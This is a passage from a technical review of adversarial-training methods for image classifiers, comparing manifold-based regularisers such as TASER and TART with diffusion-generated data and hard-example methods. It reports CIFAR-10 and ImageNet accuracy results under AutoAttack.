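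For a linear $f$ with weights $w_i$ and Gaussian data with variances $\lambda_i$, the penalty equals $\sum_i w_i^2/\lambda_i$. With variances of 10 and 0.1, a weight on the low-variance direction adds 100 times as much to the penalty as an equal weight on the high-variance one. TASER therefore discourages reliance on low-variance directions, even those that carry information about the label. The effect also appears on curved data. For points near a sphere in an 80-dimensional space, the version without the curvature term cut the average normal gradient from 0.827 to 0.055 and left the tangential gradient almost unchanged.

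On CIFAR-10, Kozyra and Reinert trained ResNet-18 networks without data augmentation and took the scores from a pretrained diffusion model. Averaged over the five kinds of adversarial training, TASER raised robust accuracy by 6.32 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.49 points. Robust accuracy here is the mean of accuracy under AutoAttack and under SPSA, a weaker attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. The gain was about 7 points under AutoAttack alone.

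The result looks like a clear shift of the curve, but it did not survive ordinary augmentation. Kozyra and Reinert repeated the TRADES experiment with random horizontal flips, and then with flips and random crops:

| Augmentation | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack | With TASER, clean | With TASER, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 22.0% | 65.9% | 29.4% |
| Flips | 72.3% | 28.7% | 65.4% | 30.0% |
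| Flips and crops | 74.1% | 34.4% | 61.9% | 25.7% |

With full augmentation, TASER lost 12.2 points of clean accuracy and 8.7 points under AutoAttack. TRADES with flips and crops beat the best TASER network by 8.2 points of clean accuracy and 5 points under AutoAttack, so augmenting the data was a better way to improve the classifier than using TASER.

Kozyra and Reinert suggest that the score model gives the wrong directions for shifted and flipped images, although they note that the experiment does not isolate this cause. A possible remedy comes from their tests on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. In those tests, the classification loss used the augmented image, the penalty used the original, and the score model was trained on augmented images. With this setup, TASER raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.30% to 92.21%. Nobody has yet tried it with adversarial training.

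Part of TASER's original gain may have come from reducing overfitting. When Kozyra and Reinert combined TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, a standard remedy for overfitting, TASER's gain shrank from 6.6 points to 2.15, with a confidence interval that included zero. TART's published gains also come from training without augmentation, so they may shrink as much when overfitting is controlled.

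Kozyra and Reinert ran a good control to test whether direction matters, though only on digits. On corrupted MNIST images, accuracy was 78.84% without a penalty and 86.43% with TASER. When they rotated every score vector by 90° and kept its length, accuracy was 82.55%, so the penalty gave about half the gain even with the wrong direction.

Their CIFAR-10 comparison gave a similar result. An unregularised network reached 89.30% clean accuracy. Penalising the size of the network's weight matrices, which uses no information about the data's geometry, raised this to 92.72%. Tangent-normal adversarial regularisation, which estimates tangent spaces with a VAE and penalises changes in prediction both along and across them, had the highest accuracy at 92.98%, only about a quarter of a point above the weight penalty.

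### Generative models as a source of training data

Tests of an on-manifold method should also compare it with other uses of the same generative model. The most successful is to generate extra images for ordinary adversarial training. In DM-AT, a 2023 recipe, a diffusion model trained on the CIFAR-10 training set generates between 1 million and 50 million labelled images. The classifier then trains on real and generated images with the TRADES loss. The attack can perturb both kinds of image in any direction within the norm ball, so most perturbations still leave the manifold.

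*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* adds a second use. Inside a diffusion model, a slightly noisy image produces a set of activations that describe its content. The method trains the classifier so that its internal features for an attacked image, $h(x+\delta)$, resemble the diffusion model's activations $r(x)$ for a slightly noisy copy of the original:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}}=L_{\mathrm{adv}}-\lambda\cos\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\,r(x)\big).$$

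Here $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the adversarial training loss, $g$ is a small trainable network that translates between the two kinds of features, and $\lambda=1.2$. The classifier does not need the diffusion model at test time. These are results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where WRN stands for WideResNet:

| Network | Generated images | Diffusion representations | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
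| WRN-34-10 | None | No | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WRN-34-10 | None | Yes | 89.18% | 57.71% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | No | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | Yes | 92.32% | 64.09% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | No | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | Yes | 93.17% | 67.86% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rise, so no interpolation is needed. A million generated images raised clean accuracy by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by 8.1, even though the network was slightly smaller. The diffusion representations improved both accuracies in every comparison and helped most without generated images.

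One control tested whether any network trained on noisy images would work as well as the diffusion model. The alignment target was an encoder with the same design, trained to classify noisy images instead of denoising them. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.62%, lower than the 63.35% without alignment, so the diffusion model's own training seems to matter.

The success of generated data fits the noise explanation of the trade-off, under which adversarial training mainly needs more examples. It also shows that a generative model can help a lot without constraining the perturbations. Anyone who has trained a generator for DMAT could use it to enlarge the training set instead. An obvious experiment would be to start from DM-AT and replace some of the norm-ball examples with on-manifold ones, keeping computation equal. No published study appears to have done this.

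### Methods for hard examples

Other recent methods improve the trade-off without a generative model by changing how a classifier learns from difficult images. Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes hard images much harder and easy ones only slightly harder. The network then memorises the hard images, and its robust accuracy on the test set falls.

Their method counts how often the network misclassifies each clean training image during the first 90 epochs, and rescales each count to a difficulty $S$ between 0 and 1. From then on, the target probability for the correct label is $1-(1-\lambda)S$, where $\lambda$ is now the target for the hardest image. If $\lambda=0.6$, an image of difficulty 0.5 has a target of 0.8, and the other nine labels share the remaining 0.2.

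On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, these were the results under A³:

| Training | Clean | A³ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the hardest 10% of images | 86.44% | 52.56% |
| Softer labels for harder images | 87.13% | 54.03% |

Removing the hardest images lowered clean accuracy by about three quarters of a point and raised robust accuracy by the same amount. Softening their labels raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, the method raised clean accuracy from 60.78% to 63.32% and robust accuracy under A³ from 28.05% to 29.68%.

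Wang and Liu also think that classifiers learn hard examples too thoroughly. They found that an adversarially trained network's scores changed less on the images where an attack succeeded than on those where it failed. They conclude that the network has learned to treat perturbations there as noise, which leaves the decision boundary in the wrong place. (The same pattern could arise if the successful attacks mostly hit images with small scores to begin with, since a small change is then enough.)

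Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT) encourages a classifier's label scores to change evenly between the original image and the attacked one. If the score for a label is 4 on the original and 1 on the attacked image, RPAT penalises any score other than 2.5 at the midpoint. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 48.00%. But when RPAT was combined with MART, another adversarial training method, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points and robust accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

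The strongest version of Wang and Liu's RPAT builds on ReBAT, an earlier method that limits overfitting, and reaches 86.76% clean accuracy and 54.97% accuracy under AutoAttack with a WRN-34-10. The interpolation test works well here because there are good baselines with both lower and higher clean accuracy. ReBAT alone reaches 85.25% clean and 54.78% under AutoAttack, and a combination of distillation and weight averaging reaches 87.45% and 53.59%. Interpolating between these baselines gives 54.0% under AutoAttack at RPAT's clean accuracy, about one point below RPAT's result.

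### Manifold methods beside the strongest classifiers

The networks that compete on RobustBench rely on adversarial training, and the strongest results below also use generated data. This table sets the manifold methods beside them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Method | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMAT with a GAN | None | 82.77% | 34.08% |
| TART | None | 83.47% | 36.58% |
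| Joint attack with Glow, plus TRADES | None | 82.70% | 49.10% |
| RPAT with ReBAT and CutMix augmentation | None | 87.57% | 55.79% |
| DM-AT, WRN-70-16 (2023) | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| DM-AT, modified WRN-70-16 (2023) | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| DM-AT, vision transformer (2025) | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| The same with diffusion representations (2026) | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |

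The best of these classifiers is about 12 points more accurate on clean images than any of the manifold methods, and 23 points more robust. Larger networks, more training and more images account for some of that difference. But network size does not explain TART's lower accuracy. An ordinary WRN-34-10, almost the same size as TART's network, reached 84.62% clean accuracy and 55.27% robust accuracy with the TRADES loss and no generated images. Those figures are about one point and almost 19 points higher than TART's.

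Combining two classifiers can also give high clean accuracy. HyperAI lists a mixed classifier with 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% accuracy under AutoAttack. The 2026 vision transformer has almost the same clean accuracy and its robust accuracy is 4 points higher, so the combination no longer offers an advantage.

On the full ImageNet set, RobustBench uses a limit of 4/255. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports results for two networks that started from DINOv3, a model pretrained on images without labels:

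| Training | ConvNeXt-B, clean | ConvNeXt-B, AutoAttack | ViT-B, clean | ViT-B, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 71.91% | 49.40% | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| With 4 million generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% | 74.67% | 54.88% |
| With diffusion representations as well | 76.30% | 56.42% | 76.86% | 55.53% |

DAT's ViT-B has higher clean accuracy, at 81.46%, but showed no measurable robustness when Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack. DMAT has no result on the full set, and its accuracies on ten broad classes cannot be compared with these results.
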